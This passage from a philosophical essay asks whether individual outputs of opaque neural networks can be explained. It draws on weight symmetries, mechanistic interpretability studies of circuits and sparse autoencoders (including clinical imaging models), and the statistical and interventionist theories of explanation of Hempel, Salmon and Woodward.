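The remaining objection is the identifiability problem, that many settings of the weights are equivalent and nobody can verify which of them produced an output. The tiny network shows what is right about this. Double the weights that lead into h₁ and halve the weight that leads out of it:

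h₁ = max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂)

score = 0.5h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5

For the woman, h₁ is now 2 instead of 1, but half of 2 is 1, so her score is still 0.5. Every other record's score also stays the same, because doubling a number before ReLU doubles the result. Any positive number works in place of 2, so infinitely many settings of the weights give the same outputs.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys changes to a network's weights that leave its output the same. Rescaling is one such change. Reordering the neurons in a layer is another, and a layer of 20 neurons has about 2.4 quintillion possible orders. Some changes in ReLU networks are less obvious. For example, a neuron whose only input has a weight of 0 will output 0 whether its constant is 0 or −1. Still, a network's behaviour often reveals a lot about its weights. Zhao and colleagues report a proof that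 for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, apart from a special case, rescaling and reordering are the only changes that leave every output the same.

So a network's behaviour doesn't determine its weights. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell whether the woman's h₁ is 1 or 2, but an engineer at the hospital can read the weights from the network's file.

Páez could ask how the engineer knows that this file produced the woman's score. Running it again wouldn't show this, because the rescaled network would also give 0.5. But the hospital's software can log which file it loaded, along with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if any number in the file does. Rejecting this evidence as too weak for knowledge would also mean that nobody knows which formula a spreadsheet used.

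For many purposes it doesn't matter which of the equivalent settings is the real one. In all of them, the woman's fast breathing puts her in the high-risk group, and her asthma lowers her score by 1. Choosing between them is a bit like choosing between inches and centimetres. Outsiders who see only the labels, not the scores, have a worse problem. They can't tell the original network from the one without h₂, and those two are not equivalent, because they give different scores (−2.5 and −0.5) to a patient with asthma who is breathing normally. If they guess wrong, their derivation will have a false premise, even though it ends in the right label.

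### The objection from unification

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, grants that the indefeasibility thesis is true on all the theories that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but points out that they omit an influential one, the unificationist account of Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher. In Kitcher's version, scientists explain things by deriving many facts from a few argument patterns, which are arguments with blanks and instructions for filling them in. For example, Newton's laws provide a pattern that gives the path of a planet or a cannonball when the blanks are filled with masses, positions and velocities. A set of patterns unifies better if it covers a wider range of phenomena, needs fewer kinds of premise and has stricter instructions.

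On this account, complexity can count against an explanation. Prasetya treats the breast-density classifier as a pattern whose blanks stand for the pixels of a mammogram. The instructions for filling the blanks are strict enough, since each blank takes only the number for its own pixel. But the pattern yields conclusions only about breast tissue, and its premises include every weight in the network. Prasetya concludes that the classifier's outputs have no unifying explanation unless someone can derive the weights from a much smaller set of principles.

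Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, reply that a derivation from a less unifying set of patterns is still an explanation, though it may advance understanding less. But Kitcher relied on unification to exclude bad derivations like the one about the spell, and he could no longer exclude them if less unifying patterns were good enough.

Erasmus and Brunet's other reply is better. They argue that unification belongs to whole theories, not single explanations, and that AI researchers do reuse the same few patterns. The ResNet-18 design, for instance, can sort images into more than 1,000 categories, most of them unrelated to medicine. They could have added that the weights, which Prasetya counts as part of the pattern, could just as well go in its blanks, as masses do in Newton's. The pattern would then contain only the rule for a neuron and the instruction to pass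 each result to the next layer, and it would cover mammograms, pneumonia patients and whatever else people use such networks for.

Explaining a network's output by listing its weights leaves millions of weights unexplained. Kitcher would regret this, since he wanted science to reduce the number of facts that people have to accept without explanation. But astronomers derive the planets' orbits from the sun's mass without explaining why the sun has that mass.

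### A derivation that nobody has read

Páez's objections therefore don't show that the derivation is false or that a hospital with the weights can't produce it. Erasmus and colleagues are right that the derivation's length affects neither its truth nor the hospital's ability to produce it. If a hospital needs only a true derivation on file to explain an output, then it can explain every output of every network it runs, and the access argument is wrong.

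Even with a full list of the weights, it is unclear whether anyone would *know* why the network gave its output. Reading the breast-density classifier's weights at one per second, day and night, would take about four months. Erasmus and colleagues mention a similar case in mathematics, the computer-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. That proof is too long for anyone to hold in mind, but it is still valuable because it assures mathematicians that the theorem is true. A doctor can already see on the screen that the network called the tissue dense, so an unread derivation of that output adds nothing to what she knows.

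The list of weights would add something if somebody learned from it what the classification depended on, such as a bright patch in one corner of the image. For the tiny network, a table of four patients was enough to show this. There is no such table for a network with 11 million weights, and the list doesn't show which weights mattered and which, like those of h₂, made no difference. Páez is right that printing the list wouldn't tell people why the network gave its output. But an engineer who has the file can still try to find out by changing any weight or switching off any neuron, then running the same mammogram through the network again to see whether the output changes.

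## What researchers learn when they look inside a network

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers experiment on a network's internals to find out which parts carry out which steps. They try to trace the network's successes and failures to particular paths through its hidden layers, which Páez said nobody could do. They hope to find a short, true account of what the important parts are doing, and don't expect anyone to follow every multiplication. Such an account would give people at least some of the access that Páez said was blocked.

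*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes two ways to explain a network's behaviour. Researchers can find the smallest part of the network that produces the behaviour, called a *circuit*, and then identify the algorithm it carries out. Or they can guess an algorithm first and then look for neurons that carry out its steps.

### Swapping activity between inputs

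The main test of such an account is the *interchange intervention*. Suppose an engineer thinks that certain neurons carry information to the rest of the network about whether a patient is breathing fast. She runs the network on two records, a base and a donor. Then she runs the base record again, but replaces the activity of those neurons with their activity from the donor run and lets the rest of the computation continue as normal. If she is right about the neurons, the output should now fit the donor's breathing. The interchange accuracy is the share of record pairs for which this happens.

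The tiny network from the previous section shows how this works. Its score was h₁ − 2h₂ − 0.5, and deleting h₂ never changed a label, so it would be natural to think that h₁ alone carries the information about breathing. Take as the base a patient with asthma who is breathing normally, for whom h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. The donor is breathing fast and has no asthma, so her h₁ is 2. Moving that 2 into the base run gives

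score = 2 − 2 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.5

The engineer predicted "high risk", but the program still prints "low risk". Her prediction is right for 14 of the 16 pairs of base and donor, so h₁ has an interchange accuracy of 87.5 per cent. The other two predictions fail because h₂ can block the effect of h₁ when someone mixes activity from two patients, although this never happens with a real record. Whether h₁ counts as the circuit therefore depends on the test and the pass mark.

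Researchers could switch neurons off instead, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. Yavuz asked a small language model ten questions about capital cities and selected 12 of its neurons. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Giving the selected neurons the activity they had on other capital questions also had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular city. The 27 per cent drop alone could have been mistaken for good evidence that they help the model recall capitals.

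### Sparse autoencoders

To swap activity, researchers must choose which parts to swap, and single neurons are often a poor choice because each helps represent many things at once. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that researchers train to describe one layer's activity on each input as a mixture of a few items, called features, from a long list. This is a bit like describing a meal by its ingredients, which are only a few of the thousands a shop sells.

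During training, an algorithm adjusts the autoencoder to make this sum as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding the layer's activity) + λ × (total strength of the features used)

The error term keeps the description accurate, and the other term keeps it short. The number λ sets how much shortness matters.

Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly, guess what it represents, and give it a name such as "enlarged heart". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the *vehicle* of a representation, which is the pattern of activity inside the network, from its *content*, which is what the pattern stands for. An autoencoder finds candidate vehicles, but researchers still have to show what they stand for and whether the network uses them. The list of features also depends on researchers' choices. If they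 choose a longer list, one feature may split into several narrower ones.

### How many explanations does a network have?

Even when an account passes the tests, other accounts may pass them equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied this in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it could test that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could separately detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first".

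Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in this network by deleting everything else, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for logical steps that fitted the activity of its neurons, and found about 536 interpretations on average, more than 45,000 in total. The number is so large partly because a neuron's activity comes in degrees, so researchers have to decide which levels count as 0 and which as 1, and different choices can turn the same neuron into a different logical step. When they started from the algorithm instead, they again found multiple explanations. They tried only two algorithms and found both in the network, and 159 ways of matching them to neurons passed the interchange test perfectly.

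Larger networks had more explanations. When researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started with algorithms. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond four didn't reduce it further. In a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers alone.

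Some of these explanations are weaker than they sound. A circuit that still computes XOR after the rest of the network is removed can compute it alone, but other parts may have contributed in the intact network. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, because the interchange test leaves the rest of the network running.

Yavuz looked for the same problem in language models that companies had trained on ordinary text. The interpretability company Goodfire had asked a large model a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar, the lion who kills Simba's father. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba". To find out how many neurons such a change takes, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that, like the riddle, require an intermediate answer. Three smaller models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, reliably answered 10 or 11 of them.

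For each of these questions, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the activity they had on a simpler question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. A few neurons were usually enough to change the answer. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. Activity from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption unrelated to the intermediate answer.

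He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared networks that do the same job. They trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory, to determine whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. Each had six hidden units and was right every time. They then tested every possible set of units by interchange. The smallest set with an accuracy above 90 per cent had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. They found similar differences between language models with the same design and training recipe but different random starting points.

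Because the 30 networks all gave the same answers, nobody could have worked out the size of a network's circuit from its answers. This supports Páez's view that people need access to inner workings, at least if they want to know *how* a network computes something. With that access, He and colleagues did find the circuits' sizes. Their result is less troubling for interpretability than it may look, because it doesn't show that any one of the networks has several correct explanations.

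### Different circuits, same mechanism

Two circuits can also look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this in five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a series of unrelated words that then began to repeat, and had to continue the repetition. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the right answer is D. The researchers searched for a circuit in each model under five conditions, with rarer words or more common words, for example, and ran each search three times, which gave them 75 circuits.

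The circuits had surprisingly few connections in common. In the largest model, two circuits from the same condition shared on average only 39 per cent of the connections that appeared in either, and two from different conditions shared 37 per cent. But connections that the search found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions between 81 and 97 per cent as much as in their own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Interchange interventions also showed that the models' internal activity was interchangeable between conditions. These results suggest that the models copy rare and common words in much the same way, though someone who compared only the circuits' structure might conclude otherwise.

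The shared connections include a mechanism that earlier researchers had described. It consists of attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Some heads mark each word with the word that came before it. Later heads use these marks to find where the current word appeared earlier and copy the word that followed it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the method did tell the two apart. They did not test whether a single component might hide different computations. They also found that a circuit can look much better under a lenient test. In the largest model, the accuracy of the core common to all five conditions rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection of its components, instead of only the connections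 that belonged to the core.

Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share a mechanism without having to identify the mechanism. They change parts of each network that lie outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism intact. If a network's internal activity is no more like that of its own altered versions than like that of the other network, they treat the two mechanisms as the same. They tried this on 600 networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Each network followed one of six known procedures, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. On a scale where 1 means that two networks can't be told apart by their activity, comparisons between sorting and counting networks averaged 0.01, while comparisons among the sorting procedures averaged 0.43. This suggests that two networks can have the same mechanism in broad outline but differ in the details.

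### When rival explanations are a problem for factivity

An explanation can satisfy factivity without being the only true one. "These four neurons are enough to change the answer" and "those five are enough" can both be true, just as either of two antibiotics may be enough to cure an infection. He et al. tested 223 claims that a set of attention heads, no larger than a stated size, was enough for a task in chat models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They established 220 of them, using a method that limits the chance of asserting a false claim to 5 per cent. They also showed that the usual practice of judging circuits by their accuracy on examples is less careful. If researchers use 100 examples, they will accept a claim that is false by half a percentage point about 38 per cent of the time.

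More detailed claims are more likely to be wrong. Suppose one researcher says that a neuron in the XOR network signals "at least one input is 1", and another says that the same neuron signals "the first input is 1 but the second is not". If these are claims about the step the network actually takes, they can't both be true. If both pass every available test, nobody knows which is right, and a researcher who picks the true one is only lucky. Having the file of weights doesn't solve this problem, although it did solve the problem of equivalent weight settings.

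Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. This is a good reply when two accounts describe a network at different levels. It doesn't help much with the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared accounts that explain the same behaviour at the same level. Méloux and colleagues also mention the option of giving up on uniqueness and judging explanations by how well they help people predict and control a model. But that alone can't satisfy anyone who accepts factivity, since false accounts, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, sometimes predict well.

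Many of these disputes wouldn't matter to a doctor. Suppose two separate groups of neurons in the pneumonia network could each carry the effect of asthma. "The asthma entry lowered her score" would be true whichever group did it. The difference would matter more to an engineer repairing the network. If she removed only one group, she might think she had solved the problem while the other went on lowering the scores of patients with asthma.

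### Inside clinical models

Most of the experiments so far used toy tasks or text. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on MedCLIP, a model that learned from chest X-rays and their written reports. The autoencoder turned the 512 numbers MedCLIP uses to describe an image into 8,192 features, of which only about 0.2 per cent were active at a time. A second AI model, MedGemma, named each feature based on the images that activated it most strongly. MedGemma then used the names to pick out which images in a new set activated each feature, a test where guessing would be right half the time. It was right at least 70 per cent of the time for 21 of the features, but for only two of MedCLIP's original numbers.

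The best feature, at 82 per cent, had a name beginning with severe fluid in the lungs. Others mixed a disease with its treatment, such as a collapsed lung "with multiple lines/tubes in place". Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a tube, so a model might recognise the tube and miss patients who don't have one yet. Testing for this would mean changing the feature and seeing how the model's output changed. Renzulli and colleagues named the features and measured how they correlated with diagnoses, but did not run such tests. The same AI model chose and checked the names, so they say medical experts still need to check them.

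In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), Wesp, Holland and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to two image models, using 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. They took the 100 features in each model that seemed to stand most clearly for one thing, and had MedGemma describe them. A separate run of MedGemma then chose the right description out of five for 70 features in one model and 83 in the other, where guessing would get about 20. The researchers named features but did not alter them to see how the models would respond, and no clinician judged the names. Their data left out scans that show disease, so the features mostly concern the body part shown and how the scan was taken.

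Wesp and colleagues report that ten features were enough to keep 87.8 per cent of one model's performance at recognising anatomy, but guessing would keep 55 per cent, because the full model scored 0.907 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A better finding came from an untrained model with random weights. Some autoencoders could rebuild its activity quite accurately, but their features were of little use for recognising anatomy. Rebuilding a layer's activity well is therefore not evidence that the features mean anything.

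Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) did intervene in *PSF-Med*, a study of medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. They found that rewording a question could switch a model's answer between yes and no, at rates from 3 to 37 per cent across nine models. They then examined 158 cases in which one of the models, MedGemma 4B, had clearly changed its answer. Using a sparse autoencoder on one of its 34 layers, they found a feature that responded strongly to formal language. Its activity was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" but only 23 for "Big heart?". A formal question containing the word "evidence" produced 342 and a casual one containing it only 68, so the feature was not just detecting that word. When the feature was active, the model tended to say yes less often.

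Sadanandan and Behzadan tested this by removing the change that the new wording had caused in the feature, while leaving the rest of the layer alone. On average, this undid 44.8 per cent of the shift between yes and no. In 23 of the 158 cases, the model went back to its original answer. These results may overstate the feature's effect, because they had picked it partly for how much it changed in these same cases. But they also switched it off for a much larger set of questions. The rate of reversals fell from 15.6 to 10.8 per cent, while accuracy fell from 78.2 to 76.9 per cent. Switching off random features made no difference. On X-rays from a hospital in Spain, switching off the chosen feature reduced reversals from 42.4 to 33.8 per cent.

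For those 23 cases, the study gives a partial but well-supported explanation of why the model's answer changed. The formal or casual wording changed this feature, and without that change the answer would have stayed the same. This is hard to reconcile with Páez's claim that nobody can explain a specific output of an opaque model. In the other 135 cases, undoing the change in the feature was not enough to restore the answer, so something else must have mattered too. The study covers a single layer of a single model, and it explains why the wording made a difference but not what the model detected in the X-ray.

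### What a mechanistic explanation has to contain

Williams and colleagues agree with the new mechanists that an explanation describes parts and what they do, and stress that a good explanation shows people how they could change the phenomenon. A list of named features describes some of the parts, but not how they affect one another or how this leads to an output. The study of wording goes further by identifying a part and showing its effect on the answer, but it leaves out most of the steps in between.

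In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook call on researchers to explain a network's whole functional organisation. They want researchers to work as biologists do, by breaking a capacity down into smaller functions, finding the parts that perform them, working out how the parts fit together, and testing the result by experiment. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone after someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Pointing to the label shows what CLIP relied on, but not why it relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers explained this by finding neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding let people predict that other labels would fool the model too.

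Kästner and Crook want this much because they are concerned with safety, and so with how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried. Páez asks only for an explanation of one output. The neurons that respond to both pictures and words explain much of why CLIP called the apple a phone, even though most of CLIP is still not understood.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets the strictest standard. An explanation must be about the model itself, describe what is really there, give the causal steps from input to output, and be refutable by experiment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. All 85 circuits in the XOR network are behaviourally faithful, but that doesn't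 show that any of them is explanatorily faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue, against the spirit of Williams and colleagues, that each model has a single ideal explanation. The experiments on uniqueness don't refute this, since there could be one correct explanation that current tests can't identify.

Some mechanistic interpretability researchers agree with Páez that someone can know every weight in a network and still not understand it. But they think people can use the weights to understand a network if humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they succeed on new cases. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism, and admit that mechanistic interpretability is hopeless without it. Páez's claim that explanation is impossible in principle can be true only if the conjecture is false for opaque models in general. The conjecture seems to hold for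 the attention heads that copy repeated words, whose algorithm can be described in a few sentences. None of the clinical studies offers a comparable account of how a network gets from a chest X-ray to a diagnosis.

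## Explaining an output from its complete causal or probabilistic context

Páez's argument allows for explaining an output through access to either the network's inner workings or the output's complete causal or probabilistic context. The second doesn't require opening the network, since a person could know every factor that makes a difference to an output without knowing how the network combines them. Páez took the word "complete" from a rule that Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, proposed for explaining single events using probabilities. Salmon was trying to replace a theory of Hempel's that had problems.

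### True premises, opposite conclusions

Many regularities in medicine hold only most of the time, so doctors can't deduce a patient's recovery from them. For these cases Hempel proposed *inductive-statistical* explanation. His main example goes like this:

1. Almost all streptococcal infections clear up quickly after treatment with penicillin.
2. John Jones had a streptococcal infection and took penicillin.
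3. So it was almost certain that Jones would recover quickly.

The premises don't guarantee the conclusion, but they make it highly probable. Hempel thought this explains the recovery because it shows that people should have expected it. If only a minority of patients recovered quickly on penicillin, the drug could not, on his theory, explain why Jones did.

But suppose that Jones's bacteria are resistant to penicillin, and that patients with resistant bacteria almost never recover quickly. Then we can argue, also from true premises, that Jones was almost certain *not* to recover quickly. This can't happen with deductions, since true premises never entail both a statement and its denial. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's ambiguity*, gives a simpler example. Suppose that most Texans are millionaires, that most philosophers are not, and that Jones is a Texan philosopher. We could then explain why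 Jones is a millionaire if he is one, or why he isn't if he is not.

Hempel responded with a *requirement of maximal specificity*. Roughly, an explanation must use the narrowest class to which current knowledge assigns the case, unless a broader class gives the same probability. Doctors who know that Jones's bacteria are resistant have to use the recovery rate for resistant infections. Hempel at first presented the requirement as a version of the principle that people should reason from all their relevant evidence. He later argued in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation* that the requirement is independent of that principle and has a different rationale.

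In its original form, the requirement makes explanation depend on what scientists know at the time. Before anyone knew of resistant bacteria, an argument that ignored them could satisfy the requirement. This is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Páez does, that whether one thing explains another depends on the facts. Páez says that Salmon's rule requires completeness so that explanation does not depend on what scientists currently know.

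### Factors that make a difference

Salmon also objected that irrelevant premises, like the spell on the salt, can get into statistical explanations too. Hempel's theory seems to let vitamin C explain why Jones's cold cleared up, because almost all colds clear up within a week if the patient takes it, even though almost all colds clear up that quickly without it.

In Salmon's theory, a factor has to make a difference to the probability. C is *statistically relevant* to B within a class A if

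P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

Here P(B | A) is the probability that a member of A has B. Vitamin C is irrelevant to recovery within the class of people with colds because they are equally likely to recover with or without it. A class is *homogeneous* for B if no further factor is relevant to B, meaning that nobody could, even in principle, divide the class into groups with different probabilities of B without first checking which members have B.

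Suppose someone asks why a patient with pneumonia died. According to the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an explanation gives the probability of death among patients with pneumonia, the class named in the question. It then divides that class into homogeneous groups, gives the probability of death in each, and identifies the patient's group. The explanation is not an argument that the patient's death was certain or even likely.

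Salmon also tells people to use the *broadest* homogeneous class. To estimate the probability that a man will live another ten years, they should consider his age, job and health but ignore his eye colour and his car's number plate. Dividing men by number plate wouldn't change the probabilities, but it would leave fewer cases in each class for estimating them and suggest that number plates matter.

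### Asthma and intensive care in numbers

The asthma pattern shows what can happen when an explanation leaves out a relevant factor. This table uses invented numbers for 10,000 patients with pneumonia, 1,000 of whom also have asthma.

| | Intensive care | Ward | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 45 of 900 died (5%) | 30 of 100 died (30%) | 75 of 1,000 died (7.5%) |
| No asthma | 36 of 900 died (4%) | 972 of 8,100 died (12%) | 1,008 of 9,000 died (11.2%) |

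In the last column, asthma looks protective. About 10.8 per cent of all the patients died, but only 7.5 per cent of those with asthma did. Asthma is therefore statistically relevant to death, and someone who saw only this column might say that a woman with asthma survived partly because of it.

The other columns suggest the opposite. Among patients in intensive care, those with asthma died slightly more often than those without, and on the ward they died two and a half times as often. They did better overall only because 90 per cent of them got intensive care, compared with 10 per cent of the other patients. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

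This is a problem for how Erasmus and colleagues extend their indefeasibility thesis to statistical explanations. They say that adding a relevant factor may raise or lower the probability of what is to be explained, but that the result is still an explanation. That's true, but the added factor can also show that the earlier explanation was wrong. A sound deduction stays sound whatever premises are added, whereas "she survived because she had asthma" turns out to be wrong once the treatment data are included. People should therefore worry more about missing factors than about length when they assess a statistical explanation.

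Even a class that is close to homogeneous can mislead. Salmon measures how far a class falls short by taking the variance of the probabilities in its homogeneous groups and multiplying it by 4. The result is 0 for a homogeneous class and 1 for an equal mixture of tosses with two-headed and two-tailed coins. If treatment were the only other relevant factor, the figure for the patients with asthma would be

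4 × [0.9 × (0.05 − 0.075)² + 0.1 × (0.30 − 0.075)²] = 0.0225.

The measure is very close to 0, even though patients on the ward died six times as often as those in intensive care. It is low because few patients were on the ward, but they are the ones an admitting doctor should worry about.

The table alone also doesn't show that intensive care saved anyone. The same numbers could have come from a hospital that admitted to intensive care only asthma patients who were likely to survive anyway. Salmon hoped to deal with such problems using statistics. A sudden drop in a barometer's reading is relevant to whether a storm is coming, but once we know that air pressure has fallen over the whole area, the reading adds no information about the storm. Salmon says that the fall in pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm, so the barometer no longer explains the storm.

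This gives the right answer about barometers, but it doesn't distinguish causes from effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistical relations among three things can be the same whether one causes the other two or they form a chain in which the first causes the second and the second causes the third. So the weather data would fit equally well with the theory that the barometer lowers the air pressure, which then brings the storm. Salmon later gave up trying to define causes by statistics alone.

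### How complete does the context have to be?

The asthma numbers show why someone might demand completeness. If a class isn't homogeneous, a factor nobody has thought of could reverse the explanation, as treatment did. Being careful isn't enough to rule this out, because whether a class is homogeneous doesn't depend on what people have checked.

But Salmon asks for less than Páez suggests. He wants only the *relevant* factors and forbids any others. He also recognises that people rarely know that a class is homogeneous. If doctors suspect that something determines which infections respond to penicillin but don't know what it is, Salmon calls the class *epistemically* homogeneous. If people know what matters but find it too much trouble to measure, as with the exact speed and angle of a tossed coin, he calls the class *practically* homogeneous. He says that people try to use such classes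 in practice.

He even allows a factor to explain an event by making the class "more nearly homogeneous". He thinks the falling barometer seems to have some explanatory value for people who don't yet know it is only a symptom. One of his examples is juvenile delinquency, where the usual statistical models come nowhere near homogeneity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So even in the theory from which Páez takes the word "complete", completeness is something to aim for. The theory gives little support to the claim that people without complete access can't get any true explanatory information.

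### A patient's death and a model's output

Suppose that, in the invented example, a woman with asthma dies of pneumonia on the ward. An explanation in Salmon's style would be that 10.8 per cent of all the patients died, but 30 per cent of those in her group did. Nobody would think that her group is homogeneous, because her age, the type of bacteria and how long she waited before coming to hospital also matter, and there are surely other factors that no one has thought of. Salmon believed that physicists had found homogeneous classes in radioactive decay, where nothing distinguishes the atoms that are about to decay from the others. Doctors have no such reason to think that they have identified every relevant factor.

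Perhaps statistics like these don't explain her death at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only the probability that an atom will decay, not why a particular atom decayed. Similarly, a doctor could say that asthma and the lack of intensive care explain why her group had a death rate of 30 per cent, but not why she was one of those who died.

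The reference class problem is the problem of choosing the class for a single case. Buchholz calls it a long-standing challenge to classical statistics and investigates whether it also arises for deep neural networks. It arises for the pneumonia network, at least in practice, because the network's records don't show whether a patient will get intensive care.

The situation is very different when we explain the network's output. Barring faults in the computer, every run of a network with exactly these weights on exactly this record gives the same output, so the output has probability 1 in the class of such runs. Salmon points out that a class is always homogeneous when all its members have the property in question, since no further factor could change the probability. A hospital that has the weights and the record therefore has a complete context for the output, which no doctor ever has for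 a death.

This explains little, and it fails Salmon's requirement that the class be the broadest homogeneous one. In the tiny network, the program printed "high risk" exactly when a patient was breathing fast, with or without asthma, so the broadest homogeneous class is everyone who is breathing fast. The class of records that match the woman's exactly is too narrow, because it separates fast-breathing patients with asthma from those without. Salmon's theory therefore keeps her breathing and discards her asthma, whereas the full derivation from the weights kept both. If the question is why her *score* was 0.5, her asthma has to stay in, because all four kinds of patient get different scores.

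For a large network, the broadest class may be very hard to describe. "All the records that the network labels high risk" would be broad enough, but it only repeats the output, and Salmon doesn't allow choosing a class by looking at the result. A useful description would describe the records themselves, and there may not be a short one.

In the 2024 chapter, Páez argues that statistical explanations of outputs are empty. If we say that a reliable cat detector labeled a picture "cat" because it very probably does so when shown a cat, we only repeat that the detector is reliable. This is a good objection to Hempel-style explanations, but Salmon's theory can do better. Suppose the detector actually responds to sofas, and the cats in its pictures are usually lying on them. Across all pictures, the presence of a cat is relevant to the output, but among pictures with sofas it makes no difference,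 so the sofa "screens off" the cat. Anyone who discovers this learns something they couldn't have learned from the detector's accuracy.

Erasmus and colleagues don't offer a statistical explanation of single outputs either. They use Hempel's theory to explain why the breast-density classifier is accurate, citing how its developers trained it and on what images. Páez rightly objects that explaining a classifier's accuracy is a different task from explaining one of its outputs.

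### Explaining with some of the causes

The easiest way to test the idea about sofas would be to edit the sofa out of a picture and run the detector again. The philosopher James Woodward has built a theory of explanation around such experiments. On his *interventionist* account, roughly, X causes Y if someone could change Y by intervening on X. The intervention can affect Y only through X, and it must not be linked to other causes of Y. Forcing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring a storm, so the barometer doesn't cause storms, though statistics alone couldn't show this.

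For Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if its causes had been different. It doesn't have to list all the causes, and the generalisation behind it doesn't have to be a universal law, as long as it continues to hold under some interventions. An explanation is deeper if it answers more of these what-if questions, but a shallow explanation can still be true.

John Snow's study of the 1854 London cholera epidemic is a good example. Two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets of south London. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company drew its water from a part of the Thames full of the city's sewage, while the Lambeth Company had recently moved its intake upstream. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, Snow counted 1,263 cholera deaths in 40,046 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 98 in 26,107 houses supplied by Lambeth. These were rates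 of about 315 and 38 deaths per 10,000 houses, respectively.

Snow had not intervened on anything, but the arrangement of the pipes gave him much of the evidence that an experiment would have. Neighbours with different water suppliers breathed the same air and often lived in similar conditions, so the many doctors who blamed cholera on bad air could not easily explain the difference in deaths. Snow could say why one group of houses had so many more deaths and what people should do about it, even though he didn't know which organism was responsible. Robert Koch identified the bacterium as the cause only in the 1880s, so Snow had access to neither the inner workings of the disease nor its complete context.

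His explanation is less certain for any particular death. If the Southwark and Vauxhall customers had drunk Lambeth water and died at the Lambeth rate, about 38 of every 315 deaths would still have happened. A given customer who died would probably have survived with Lambeth water, but nobody could test that.

The same reasoning helps the admitting doctor. Suppose the hospital in the invented example started giving intensive care to only 10 per cent of patients with asthma, as it does with everyone else. If the death rates for each kind of treatment stayed the same, the overall rate for patients with asthma would rise from 7.5 per cent to

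0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%.

The doctor doesn't need to know how intensive care works, or everything else that affects survival, to see that this would be a terrible idea. But she does need good reason to think that the death rates would stay the same, and therefore that the patients now in intensive care aren't there because they were healthier to begin with.

Woodward's account seems well suited to neural networks, and it's a little odd that neither side of the dispute about Páez's argument relies on it. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because they think it includes pragmatic elements, such as whether an explanation is deep or satisfying, which shouldn't affect whether something can be explained. Páez says a theory of this kind would have been a more natural choice for them because it doesn't depend on physical laws or mechanisms, but he objects to how AI researchers apply it.

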